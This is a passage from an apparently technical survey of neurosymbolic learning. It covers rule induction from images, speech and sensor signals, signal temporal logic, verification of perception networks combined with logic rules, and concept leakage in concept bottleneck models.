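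The 2021 version adds a neural network so that the engine can start from images. *Making Sense of Raw Input (Extended Abstract)* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the work, describes two ways the researchers used this network. In one test, they trained a network beforehand to recognise digits and gave the system sequences of ambiguous images. If the network assigned both 0 and 2 a probability above 10% for an image, the system recorded "0 or 2" as a fact. The engine then looked for a simple pattern in the whole sequence, and that pattern could show which digit was meant.

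The other test used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. This time the researchers trained nothing beforehand. Each input was a noisy black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels and the player's move. The researchers wrote the neural network as a logic program so that a solver could search for the network's weights and the rules of the game at the same time.

From one sequence of 17 steps, the system learned 12 rules. Four describe how the man moves, four define invented predicates for pushing a block in each direction, and four describe how a pushed block moves. The researchers could prove these rules correct for Sokoban worlds of any size. This matters for planning because a model that predicts each step with 99% accuracy has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right, if its errors are independent.

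However, the researchers divided each image into a grid of 16 squares in advance, so the system did not have to find the objects or their boundaries. The method also needs a network with binary values, because the solver can't handle continuous arithmetic. Cunnington and colleagues note that such networks are currently limited to fairly small sizes.

### Clustering image parts without labels

Meta_Abd and NSIL are given a list of possible concepts, but not which image shows which concept. γILP, which Gao and colleagues presented in April 2026, is designed to work without the list too. It sorts parts of images into clusters, learns rules about the clusters and names the clusters afterwards.

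The main test used Kandinsky patterns, which are synthetic pictures of red, blue and yellow circles, squares and triangles on a grey background. The only labels say whether a whole picture is positive or negative. γILP works as follows:

1. The researchers cut out every area that isn't grey, so each cut-out shows one object.
2. A neural network trained on other data turns each object into a list of numbers.
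3. The system groups objects with similar numbers into clusters. One cluster might contain red triangles and another yellow triangles.
4. A second network learns which clusters, or pairs of clusters, distinguish positive pictures from negative ones. The system adjusts the clusters during this training.
5. The system extracts rules from this network. At first, their predicates are placeholders such as `p1`.
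6. A vision-language model looks at the objects in the relevant clusters and suggests a meaning for each placeholder.

A rule may classify a picture as positive when `p1(V, R)` holds, which means only that the picture contains an object from cluster V and another from cluster R. The name comes from the last step.

Gao and colleagues used three tasks, each with 30 training pictures and 30 test pictures. In the first, a picture is positive if it contains at least one red object, and in the second, if it contains at least one triangle. In the harder "two pairs" task, a positive picture has two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair have the same shape, but only one pair also has the same colour. The table shows the accuracy of several methods. RIPPER is an older rule learner that received clusters produced in a similar way, and the last three systems are vision-language models from 2025.

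| Method | One red | One triangle | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| γILP with a vision transformer | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| γILP with a variational autoencoder | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| RIPPER with a vision transformer | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 78% | 67% |
| o3 | 63% | 37% | 50% |

The first two methods use different networks to turn objects into numbers. The vision transformer clearly worked better, so much of γILP's success depends on a network trained before any rule learning begins. RIPPER also solved both easy tasks, which suggests that success on those tasks came mostly from the clusters. However, RIPPER's rules list cluster numbers, and Gao and colleagues could not work out the idea behind its rules for the two-pair task.

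These figures are also optimistic, because the researchers ran each experiment ten times and reported the highest accuracy. With 30 test pictures, half of them positive, random guessing would reach about 64% on average in the best of ten runs. A score of 64% on the two-pair task is therefore no evidence of learning, and 75% is modest.

The two-pair task shows how naming placeholders can change a program. One placeholder referred to triangles of different colours and another to circles of different colours. The researchers merged the suggested meanings into one rule, under which a picture is positive if two objects have the same shape and different colours. This rule finds every positive picture but also accepts some negative ones, because it ignores the second pair. It also applies to squares, which neither original rule mentioned, so the final rule is a generalisation of the clusters that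 the network used.

γILP did better on relations between digits. The researchers took standard ILP tasks, such as learning which numbers are even, and replaced each number with a handwritten digit. They supplied the relations, including which image comes after which, and set the number of clusters to ten. The system learned complete rules for predecessor, odd, even and less than. It could not learn complete rules for multiples of three or five within the time limit, because these need at least four and six variables.

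### Vision-language models as a source of predicates

A vision-language model can propose a predicate, such as "contains a red object", and judge whether the predicate holds in a particular image. A model can be good at one of these tasks but not the other.

Gao and colleagues report that GPT-5 stated the correct rule for the "one red" task, that a picture is positive if it contains any red shape. Yet its best accuracy in classifying the test pictures was only 38%, which is worse than guessing. A simple program with a reliable colour detector could have applied the same rule without error. Gemini 2.5 Pro both found and applied the correct rules on the two easy tasks. None of the three models found the correct rule on the two-pair task. o3 proposed that all the objects in a positive picture have the same colour, which was wrong for every positive picture.

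The models also sometimes relied on names. In the digit tasks, the researchers replaced the name of each relation with a random string, so that a model could not use the meaning of a word such as "odd". With the names hidden, o3 repeated the examples it had seen instead of learning a general rule for odd numbers, but it produced the correct rule when given the real names. A model that relies on names may do well on familiar concepts but struggle to discover new ones. GPT-5, however, learned complete rules for all six tasks with the names hidden.

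Naming a cluster is easier than finding a rule, but it can still be ambiguous. Gao and colleagues asked the three models what a cluster of triangles had in common. GPT-5 called the objects triangles, Gemini 2.5 Pro called them isosceles triangles, and o3 added that they all pointed upwards. The researchers concluded that these slightly different answers had the same meaning. All three fit the pictures, but they would give different results for a triangle that pointed down or had three unequal sides.

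Bongard problems are a more demanding test of whether a model can find the right concept. Each problem shows six drawings that share a property and six that don't, and the solver has to describe the difference. In *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024), Antonia Wüst and colleagues found that vision-language models often failed to do this, even with simple concepts such as spirals. The models still made mistakes when the researchers told them the concept and asked whether it applied to a drawing. Newer models may do much better, but their high scores on the coloured grids of ARC-AGI don't show whether they do, because models usually receive those grids as numbers and don't have to interpret a drawing.

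Errors in judging individual images also make it harder to choose between proposed predicates. If a model judges each of the 12 drawings in a Bongard problem with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, a learner that requires a rule to fit every drawing will reject the correct concept almost half the time. A learner that allows some mismatches might accept a wrong concept.

### From test images to photographs

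Most of these experiments used images without the main difficulties of ordinary photographs. An MNIST image has 784 brightness values and shows one digit in the centre, and the Sokoban images have 400 black or white pixels. A 12-megapixel colour photograph has 36 million values. It may show many objects that partly hide each other, and nobody has divided it into squares or cut out the relevant parts. GeoILP, the geometry dataset from the section on symbolic data, also has an image version, but the systems its creators ran failed even when given the facts directly.

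Even slightly harder images can lower accuracy. Cunnington and colleagues repeated the hitting set test with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. NSIL still learned the correct rules, but the network's accuracy on individual images fell from 99.3% to 89.7%, and the accuracy of the final answers fell from 99.6% to 87.5%. Since the rules were correct in both cases, the extra errors came from the network.

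The strongest result on ordinary photographs comes from Propper. Hillerström and Burghouts used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and chose "a person next to a car" as the target. Grounding DINO, a detector that other researchers had already trained, found the people and cars. The system again learned from eight positive and eight negative images, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with different examples.

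Propper's average F1 score was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for a support vector machine, a standard statistical method. Popper scored between 0.32 and 0.60, depending on the cut-off for detections. A second version of Propper, with a different scoring method, reached 0.75.

This shows that a rule learner can find a useful relation in real photographs from very few examples. But the researchers limited the test to 1,728 photographs with at most two people and two cars, and they supplied the relations `is_on` and `is_close`. The target was also simple enough for a person to write by hand. None of the joint learning experiments described here used photographs.

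The learned programs were short, but their meaning was not always obvious. The best one, which Propper found in two of the five runs, classified every test image correctly:

```
f(A) :- has_object(A, B), person(B), is_on(B, C), car(C).
```

Read literally, this program describes a person on a car, although the target was a person next to one. The system calculates `is_on` from the positions of the detected objects in the image, so `is_on` may also hold when someone is standing in front of a car. Another program, with an F1 score of 0.88, requires the same object to be both a person and a car.

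## Can rules be learned from speech and sensor signals?

Speech recordings usually store 16,000 numbers per second, each measuring the sound wave at one instant. A person produces perhaps a dozen speech sounds in that time. An ILP system would need those sounds as facts, but the recording does not mark where one ends and the next begins. The tongue and lips move towards the next sound before the current one ends, so the k in "key" differs from the k in "cool". The same word also sounds different when a child says it than when an adult does, and varies between fast and slow speakers.

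### From phonetic rules to neural recognisers

The earliest speech recognisers, in the 1950s, compared a recording with stored patterns. Later systems used two sets of hand-written rules, one to turn the sound into phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language, and another to combine phonemes into words. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* (Magerman, 1994) reports that such rules worked for one speaker and a small vocabulary but never scaled up to general speech. In 1971, a US defence research agency asked five groups to build recognisers for 1,000 words on a narrow subject, with an error rate below 10%. One of the systems, HARPY, relied on a network of every sentence it could recognise, which becomes unworkable as the vocabulary grows.

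Hidden Markov models then replaced the rules. These statistical models treat phonemes as hidden states that produce sounds with certain probabilities, which are estimated from transcribed recordings. Nobody has to write down what a phoneme sounds like, and the system can be adapted to a new speaker by retraining it instead of rewriting rules. Magerman saw no theoretical reason why rules could not do the same job, but no rule-based system had come close.

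Hidden Markov models dominated speech recognition for more than three decades, until neural networks began to take over in 2012 (*Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition*, 2017). Deep learning cut word errors by more than half, according to Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues in *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023). Many current systems are single networks that turn sound directly into text, without a separate phoneme stage.

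Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, compare 86 speech recognisers in a table they keep up to date. They measure the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In March 2026, the best average for short English recordings was 5.4%. Other languages can be much harder. For Bambara, which is spoken in Mali, *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports error rates above 100% for every version of OpenAI's Whisper tested. This is possible because the models added words that nobody had said.

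A rule learner can therefore get fairly reliable English text from speech, but it still has to turn the text into facts.

### Learning the sound rules of a language

Rules work much better once someone has transcribed the speech. *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (Ellis, Albright and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that learns how the sounds of words change when a language adds endings. Its input is a table of words written as phonemes, each paired with its meaning, such as "cat, plural".

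English plurals show the kind of rule it looks for. The ending sounds like z in "dogs", s in "cats" and əz in "horses", where ə is the first vowel in "about". A single ending, z, and two rules explain all three:

1. Insert ə between a hissing sound, such as s, and the ending z.
2. At the end of a word, turn z into s and d into t if the sound before it is an unvoiced consonant, such as t or k. (Unvoiced means that the vocal cords do not vibrate.)

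"Dogs" keeps its z because g is voiced. In "cats", the second rule changes the z to an s. In "horses", the first rule inserts a vowel before the z, so the second no longer applies. If the second rule came first, it would change the z before the vowel was inserted. The second rule also explains why "walked" ends in a t sound.

These rules are short because linguists had already described each phoneme by features such as "voiced" and "nasal", so one condition can cover a whole group of sounds. When Ellis and colleagues gave the system a simpler set of features, it solved fewer problems.

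The system starts with a small set of rules, finds a word that they get wrong, and uses a solver to look for a small change to the rules that corrects the error. The researchers tested it on 70 textbook problems from 58 languages. It recovered all the correct word stems in 60% of the problems and most of the stems in 79%. The researchers also graded the rules for 15 randomly chosen problems and found that they were usually right when the stems were. After the system learned which forms of rule recur across languages, it solved an average of 31% more of each of the hardest problems.

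This is a strong result for rule learning, but textbook problems are much simpler than a whole language. Each has at most a few hundred words, which the textbook's author chose to illustrate a few patterns. That choice can also create accidental patterns. In one Polish problem, every stem happened to contain the vowel o or u, and one of the alternative solutions included a rule for this. The researchers left the problem of learning from the sound itself to future work.

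### Why physical units help

Many sensors are easier to interpret than a microphone. A thermometer on a motor gives one number in degrees, and anyone can understand the condition "above 80 °C for 10 seconds". The manufacturer has already done part of g by calibrating the instrument, so 80 means the same thing on every motor. A brightness of 181 in a photograph has no fixed meaning because it depends on the lighting and the camera's settings.

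Units make rules readable when people already describe the target in terms of the quantity measured, as they describe overheating in terms of temperature. A microphone also measures a physical quantity, air pressure, but people can't tell from a single pressure reading which word someone spoke, so the unit doesn't make a rule about words readable.

A readable condition can still mislead. If the thermometer is on the motor's casing, a predicate called `motor_temperature` doesn't show that the bearing inside may be much hotter.

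### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions on measurements over time. In STL, the motor condition might be

F[0, 3600] G[0, 10] (temp > 80).

G[a, b] means that a condition holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now, and F[a, b] means that it holds at at least one of those moments. The whole formula is true if the temperature stays above 80 for a ten-second period that begins within the next hour.

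A formula also has a *robustness*, a number that measures how clearly a recording satisfies or violates it. For the condition temp > 80, the robustness at any moment is the temperature minus 80. G takes the lowest value in its interval and F takes the highest. The formula is true if the result is positive and false if it is negative.

Suppose we have recordings of four motors and want to learn the threshold.

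| Motor | Did it fail? | Highest reading (°C) | Highest level exceeded or matched for 10 seconds (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 86 | 84 |
| B | yes | 93 | 88 |
| C | no | 95 | 76 |
| D | no | 74 | 71 |

No threshold on the highest reading works, because motor C briefly got hotter than both motors that failed. But over ten seconds, any threshold from 76 to just under 84 separates the two groups. With a threshold of 80, the robustness is 4 for A, 8 for B, −4 for C and −9 for D. Any other threshold would bring A or C closer to the boundary, so 80 leaves the largest margin for error.

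*From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) uses this idea to learn rules about mobile network performance. The method multiplies the robustness by 1 for positive recordings and by −1 for negative ones. The product is positive whenever the formula classifies a recording correctly, so the learner can adjust the formula's parameters to increase it.

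The learner also has to find the structure of the formula. The method in *An Efficient Formula Synthesis Method with Past Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) goes through a set of templates with blanks for the numbers, finds good values for each template, and joins the resulting formulas with "or". Changing a threshold in one direction can only make a formula harder to satisfy, so the method saves time by skipping values that can't help. For instance, if a threshold of 90 already misses a motor that failed, the method doesn't need to check 95.

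In *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification*, Liang, Cardona and colleagues (2024) instead build a decision tree with a simple STL formula at each branching point. They use an optimisation program to choose the formulas and the shape of the tree together. The training data are labelled recordings, such as ships' routes marked as safe or unsafe. They tested the method in three case studies, one with two classes, one with more than two and one with a complex formula. They report better classification than with earlier methods.

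STL formulas stay short when each condition concerns one measurement. If failure depends on a weighted sum of temperature, pressure and speed, separate thresholds have the staircase problem described earlier.

### Rules about the shape of a curve

Sometimes the shape of a signal matters more than its level. A doctor reading an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, looks for dips and peaks. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) describes NeurRL, a forerunner of γILP that learns rules about such shapes without a list of named features.

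Like γILP, NeurRL sorts pieces of the input into clusters and extracts rules from a neural network trained on those clusters. Here the pieces are short overlapping snippets of a recording, typically two to five points long. NeurRL also divides the recording into about ten regions, so that a rule can specify where a snippet occurs. One rule for electrocardiograms has this form:

```
positive :- pattern2(X), region1(X), pattern1(Y), region2(Y).
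```

X and Y are snippets. `pattern2` means only that a snippet belongs to cluster 2, and `region1` means that it starts in a certain part of the recording. The researchers looked at the matching snippets and interpreted the rule as a fall between points 15 and 25, followed by a rise between points 30 and 40. The rule matched 89% of the positive recordings, and 83% of the recordings it matched were positive. A cardiologist would still have to work out what the fall and rise mean medically.

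Because regions have fixed positions, the recordings also have to line up. If a recording started ten points earlier, the same fall could land in a different region, just as shifting the handwritten seven moved its strokes to different pixels.

Another rule, for electricity demand in Italy, is easier to interpret because readers already know what the hours and the measured quantity mean. Each recording gives hourly demand for one day, and the task is to tell the colder half of the year from the warmer half. The rule tests for low demand at around points 18 to 19, which is early evening. A plausible reason is that people need less lighting in summer.

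NeurRL's rules averaged 84.2% accuracy on 13 standard datasets, slightly below the 85.9% of the best earlier method in the comparison, which dates from 2019. The network from which NeurRL extracts the rules reached 89.1%, but anyone who uses the network for its extra accuracy is not using the readable rules. The 84.2% may also be too high, because the researchers describe using test data to decide which rules to keep.

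### Event rules from surveillance videos

CAVIAR is a collection of 28 surveillance videos that researchers often use to test rules about events, such as two people meeting or walking together. Human annotators labelled what each person was doing in every frame, such as walking or standing still, and the rule learners started from those labels and the people's positions. Their results are therefore not evidence that ILP can learn from raw video. *Probabilistic Event Calculus for Event Recognition* (2012) states explicitly that its experiments did not process the raw video. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026) still uses the dataset in this way.

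Most of this work uses the Event Calculus, a logic for reasoning about what changes over time. Two general rules, simplified here, apply to any event F:

```
holds(F, T+1) :- initiated(F, T).
holds(F, T+1) :- holds(F, T), not terminated(F, T).
```

An event holds once something starts it and continues until something ends it, so the learner has to find out what starts and ends each event. *Online Learning of Event Definitions* (Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras, 2016) gives an example in which two people start moving together if both are walking, they are less than 25 units apart, and their directions differ by less than 45 degrees. The angle has a clear meaning, but the distance is measured between positions in the image, so 25 units cover more ground far from the camera than close to it.

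Their system, OLED, reads the data once and starts with very general rules, to which it gradually adds conditions. To decide when it has seen enough examples to choose between two conditions, it uses the Hoeffding bound,

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of a wrong choice. With δ = 0.00001, as in their experiments, ε is 0.076 after 1,000 examples and 0.024 after 10,000. OLED adds the better condition once its average score is ahead by more than ε. The bound assumes independent examples, but consecutive video frames are very similar, so the real risk is probably higher.

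On the full dataset, OLED's rules had an F1 score of 0.79 for meetings, compared with 0.74 for rules written by experts. For moving together, the scores were 0.73 and 0.68. On part of the data, OLED learned its rules in under half a minute, while an earlier ILP system took about two hours. OLED's rules were slightly less accurate than the earlier system's.

These scores may be a poor guide to performance on new scenes. In *XLOG*, a company white paper, Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026) found that the version of CAVIAR used by earlier rule learners contains duplicates, and that two of the videos appear in both the training and the test data. When they removed the duplicates and kept each scene in only one set, their own system's F1 score for meetings fell to zero. One group of related scenes contained 1,323 of the 1,812 frames with meetings, and the rule that described those frames matched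 none of the other 489. They did not rerun OLED, which might do better because it has a larger vocabulary.

Dubrovin and colleagues also tried to learn one of the input facts, whether two people are close together. They gave a small neural network the people's coordinates and trained it only on how well the resulting rules predicted meetings. In deciding whether a meeting was taking place at a given moment, the system had an average F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.79 using a fixed distance cutoff. But when it had to learn what starts a meeting, its score was almost zero. Both tests used the original data with the duplicates, and annotators still supplied the facts about what each person was doing.

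*NeSyA* (2024) starts from the video itself. A neural network interprets the images, but people supplied the logical part, a three-state diagram of how events begin and end. None of these CAVIAR experiments learned both perception and the event rules from video.

Ship data has clearer units, because many ships broadcast their position and speed. Dubrovin and colleagues used such data from the area around Brest in France to learn when two ships are meeting at sea. The labels came from an existing hand-written rule, so the task was to rediscover that rule. The system could not learn all of it, because its vocabulary lacked predicates for two conditions: that a meeting lasts at least 240 seconds and that it does not involve tugs or pilot boats. Without these conditions, the rest of the rule finds every meeting, but about half of the moments it flags are wrong, which gives an F1 score of 0.66.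 The learned rules scored 0.67, and giving them different weights raised the score to 0.74.

### Signals whose readings have no useful names

Lidar uses laser pulses to measure distances in metres. A sensor on a car can produce more than a million of these measurements per second, but no single one identifies a pedestrian. A pedestrian appears as a group of points whose shape changes with distance, posture and clothing, so lidar data poses the same problem as an image of a handwritten seven.

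Vibration is sometimes easier. Engineers convert the signal into a spectrum, which shows how strong the vibration is at each frequency. For some faults, they can calculate where to look. Suppose a bearing has eight balls, each a quarter as wide as the circle on which their centres lie, and its shaft turns 30 times per second. In a simple bearing of this kind, damage to the fixed outer ring causes a peak at about

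8/2 × 30 × (1 − 1/4) = 90 Hz.

When a formula links a fault to a particular frequency, a rule about vibration at 90 Hz is as meaningful as one about temperature. But many faults have no such formula. They cause small changes at hundreds of frequencies, and engineers have no names for these patterns.

Brain recordings are harder still, because the voltage measured by an electrode on the scalp combines signals from huge numbers of neurons with interference from blinks and muscles. A rule such as "electrode 3 stays below −12 microvolts for 50 milliseconds" is precise, and anyone with the recording can check it, but a reader can't tell from it whether the person is about to move their hand. To learn readable rules about intended movements, or about pedestrians, a system needs facts expressed in those terms, and in practice a neural network has to supply them.

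## What does transparency still cover when a neural network supplies the facts?

Suppose a self-driving car uses a perception network to interpret camera images and a logic program to decide what to do. The network is g, and it turns each image into facts such as `pedestrian(img1)`, which means that someone is in the car's path. The program is h, and it has two rules:

```
stop(X) :- pedestrian(X).
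stop(X) :- red_light(X).
```

If the car drives on while someone is crossing, the program correctly explains that neither `pedestrian` nor `red_light` was among the facts. But it doesn't explain why the network failed to detect the person.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), who build neurosymbolic systems, summarise discussions at a workshop of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They write that the explanations these systems give are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not by themselves explain how the network produced its symbols. They still consider the systems interpretable by design, provided that the reasoning is not too complex and that the symbols mean the same thing in the network and in the rules. The rules also have to remain in the finished system. Some methods use rules only as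 a penalty during training, which leaves no program to read afterwards.

The benefits that supporters claim for learned rules therefore look different for the whole system.

| Benefit | The rules h | The whole system h(g(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A person can read every rule | The rules stay readable, but the network's weights are not |
| Simulating | A person can work out the answer from the facts | Nobody can work out the facts from the pixels by hand |
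| Verifying | A proof covers every possible set of facts | The proof protects people only when the facts are true |
| Editing | Changing a line has a visible effect | Correcting a rule is easy, but correcting a detector usually means retraining it |
| Robustness | The same facts always give the same answer | A small change to the image can change a fact, and so the answer |

A person cannot simulate the network by hand because the input is too large. A colour image of 240 by 320 pixels has 230,400 values. At one multiplication per second, a person would need 64 hours to calculate a single weighted sum of them, and a network computes many such sums.

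### From a proof about facts to a guarantee about the road

Resolution can easily prove that the car's program is safe in the following sense:

for every set of facts z, if z contains `pedestrian`, then h(z) = stop.

What passengers and pedestrians want is a different statement:

for every image x, if x shows a pedestrian in the car's path, then h(g(x)) = stop.

To get from one to the other, we have to prove that g produces the fact `pedestrian` for every image that shows a pedestrian. That proof needs a formal definition of "shows a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, and nobody has one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) points out that a similar definition for stop signs would have to cover every possible position, shape, angle and colour of a stop sign. If engineers could write such a definition, they could program a detector from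 it and would not need machine learning.

Testing can partly fill the gap. If the network detects 99% of the pedestrians in a set of test images, the proof about h implies that the car stops for at least 99% of them. If the network misses none in 3,000 independent images, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000. But these results apply only to images like those in the test. A network tested in summer may do much worse in snow, and we could not tell this from the proof about h.

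Marra and colleagues make a similar point about "shields", symbolic layers that check a system's actions and block unsafe ones. A shield's guarantees also depend on assumptions about perception.

### Using a second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues replace the missing definition with another neural network, which they call a specification network. For a car, they would train one only to recognise stop signs. The requirement then becomes that the driving network must slow down whenever the specification network detects a stop sign. Both parts of this requirement concern network outputs, so a computer can check it. The method translates the networks into arithmetic constraints and uses a solver to search for an input that violates the requirement. If no such input exists, the requirement holds for every possible image.

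Their experiments used handwritten digits and German traffic signs rather than a driving network. They reduced the traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels, and each network had between 10 and 105 hidden units. They checked three requirements in a total of 2,200 tasks:

- If the specification network recognises a certain class, such as a particular sign, the main network chooses that class.
- If an image resembles the training data, the main network classifies it with high confidence.
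- Two networks with different designs give nearly the same output for every image.

The solver proved the requirement about recognising a class for all the traffic sign networks. It ran out of time on one digit task and found counterexamples in all the rest. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to meet these requirements, and they wanted to show that the method works, not that the networks are safe. They suspect that the low resolution of the images helped the proofs succeed.

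A successful proof shows only that the driving network agrees with the specification network. If both fail to detect a stop sign covered in snow, the requirement still holds. Any driving network would pass the check against a specification network that never detected anything. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the two on different data, and suggest that regulators could provide specification networks. This would make shared mistakes less likely, but the guarantee would still depend on what a network has learned to classify as a stop sign.

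### Verifying perception and rules together

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, treat the networks and the rules as one calculation. In their driving example, two networks receive the same image. A detector estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and an action selector estimates the probabilities of braking and accelerating. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to accelerate exactly when it does not brake. The probability that the outputs obey the rules is

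p(brake) + p(accelerate) × (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(car in front)).

The rules always allow braking, but they allow accelerating only if the road is clear. If the four probabilities are 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, in the order they appear in the formula, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

The researchers tested whether this result stays above 0.5 when every pixel value can change by up to a small amount ε. Their method calculates a lower and an upper limit for each number, first through the layers of the networks and then through the formula. Suppose the networks' limits are 0.6 to 0.8 for braking, 0.2 to 0.4 for accelerating, 0.5 to 0.7 for a red light and 0.7 to 0.9 for a car in front. The lower limit for the result is then 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606, so the image passes. This limit is slightly too low, because braking and accelerating must add up to 1, which keeps the result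 at 0.612 or above. The method may therefore fail to confirm that an image is safe from such changes, but it never confirms one that isn't.

An exact method might have to check every combination of lower and upper limits, or more than a million combinations for 20 facts. Manginas and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard. Roughly, this means it is at least as hard as a search in which checking each candidate requires solving a hard counting problem.

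The test of the approximate method used 240-by-320-pixel frames from 22 dashcam videos. Both networks had six layers and were more than 96% accurate. Checking one image took about a tenth of a second.

| Largest change to each pixel value (ε) | Test images verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one step in an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels is about 0.004. Even the largest change in the table is a quarter of a step, far too small to see. The calculated limits get looser with each layer, so the 0% does not mean that such changes would cause violations. The researchers expect larger changes to become verifiable if engineers train the networks with verification in mind.

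The calculation handled the rules well. In a separate test on adding five handwritten digits, with ε at 0.001, it verified 76.7% of the sums, compared with 78.3% when the researchers treated the addition rules exactly. Verifying the network exactly was much slower. Marabou, the solver that Xie and colleagues had extended, averaged 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

However, the result still does not guarantee safe driving, for the same reason as before. Suppose the detector misses a red light and assigns a probability of 0.05 to a red light and 0.05 to a car in front. If the action selector accelerates with a probability of 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.91, so the system passes the check even as the car drives through the red light.

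### Correcting facts in a concept bottleneck model

When a perception network supplies the facts, people can edit those facts as well as the rules. Researchers have studied this mainly in concept bottleneck models, where g predicts concepts, which are human-named properties such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and h uses only those predictions to choose an answer, such as a bird's species. Here h is usually a weighted sum or a small neural network rather than a logic program, but the system has the same two stages. If g misses a bird's black wings, an expert can correct that concept, and h then recalculates the species.

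For this to work as expected, the value for "black wings" should carry only information about black wings. According to Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, standard training doesn't ensure this. It requires each value to predict its concept but doesn't limit what else the value can encode. Any such extra information is called leakage.

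Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrate leakage with two concepts, c₁ and c₂. Each is either 0 or 1, and the answer y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. In one model, g learned the concepts separately from h and passed on only zeros and ones, so its values for c₁ could not contain extra information. In others, g and h learned together, and g could pass on any number between 0 and 1. When this joint training gave little weight to predicting the concepts correctly, the value for c₁ also revealed c₂ and y. Its distribution looked more like that of y than that of c₁.

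For example, a model might give c₁ a value of 0.1 when both concepts are absent and 0.4 when only c₂ is present. With a cut-off of 0.5, both values correctly count as c₁ being absent, so the model passes a test of concept accuracy. But the value of c₁ also gives h information about whether c₂ is present. If an expert changes the 0.4 to 0, which looks like a harmless clarification, h no longer receives that information and may give the wrong answer.

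### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another, and entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a variable. If ĉ is the predicted value of a concept and c is its true value, the leakage from the answer into that concept is

I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y),

or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Then y has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the true c₁ reveals 0.31 bits of this, or 38%. A predicted value that gave the answer away completely would reveal 100%, so its leakage score would be 0.62. A similar score measures how much one concept reveals about another.

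The researchers then compared pairs of models with almost identical accuracy on synthetic data. In one pair, both models predicted the concepts and the answers with 100.0% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as possible, but the other fell 67 percentage points short. In two other pairs, the worse models fell 30 and 14 points short. The leakage scores identified the worse model every time. The correlation between the answer leakage score and this shortfall was 0.72 on photographs of birds and 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions, so the score is a useful warning but doesn't precisely predict the shortfall.

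Leakage was more common when training gave little weight to the concepts, when g could pass on detailed numbers instead of zeros and ones, and when the list of concepts was incomplete. Giving the concepts more weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead define leakage as how much the predicted concepts reveal about the answer to someone who already knows all the true concepts. In the two-concept example this is zero, however much the value for c₁ reveals, because the true concepts already determine the answer. The two measures can therefore give different results for the same model. Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure mainly on synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates mostly followed the expected trend, although a few were negative, which is impossible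 for the quantity itself. They also note that some leakage can occur even when g passes on only zeros and ones.

Replacing h with a logic program doesn't rule out leakage. Suppose the program's rule is that y holds if c₁ or c₂ does, and it calculates the probability of y as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of c₁ and c₂. If only c₂ is present and p₂ is 0.9, the correct value p₁ = 0 gives y a probability of 0.90, while the wrong value p₁ = 0.4 gives 0.94. Training only on the final answer therefore favours the wrong value. Less leakage is possible in systems such as Popper and Aleph, which accept only facts that are true or false.

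Almudévar and colleagues instead add a training penalty that pulls each concept's value towards one fixed number when the concept is present and another when it is absent. This leaves little room for the value to carry other information. But if the list of concepts is incomplete, the model may need that other information to reach the right answer.

### A defence of leakage

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of an incomplete list of concepts. A model recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the list does not include this. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes that information too.

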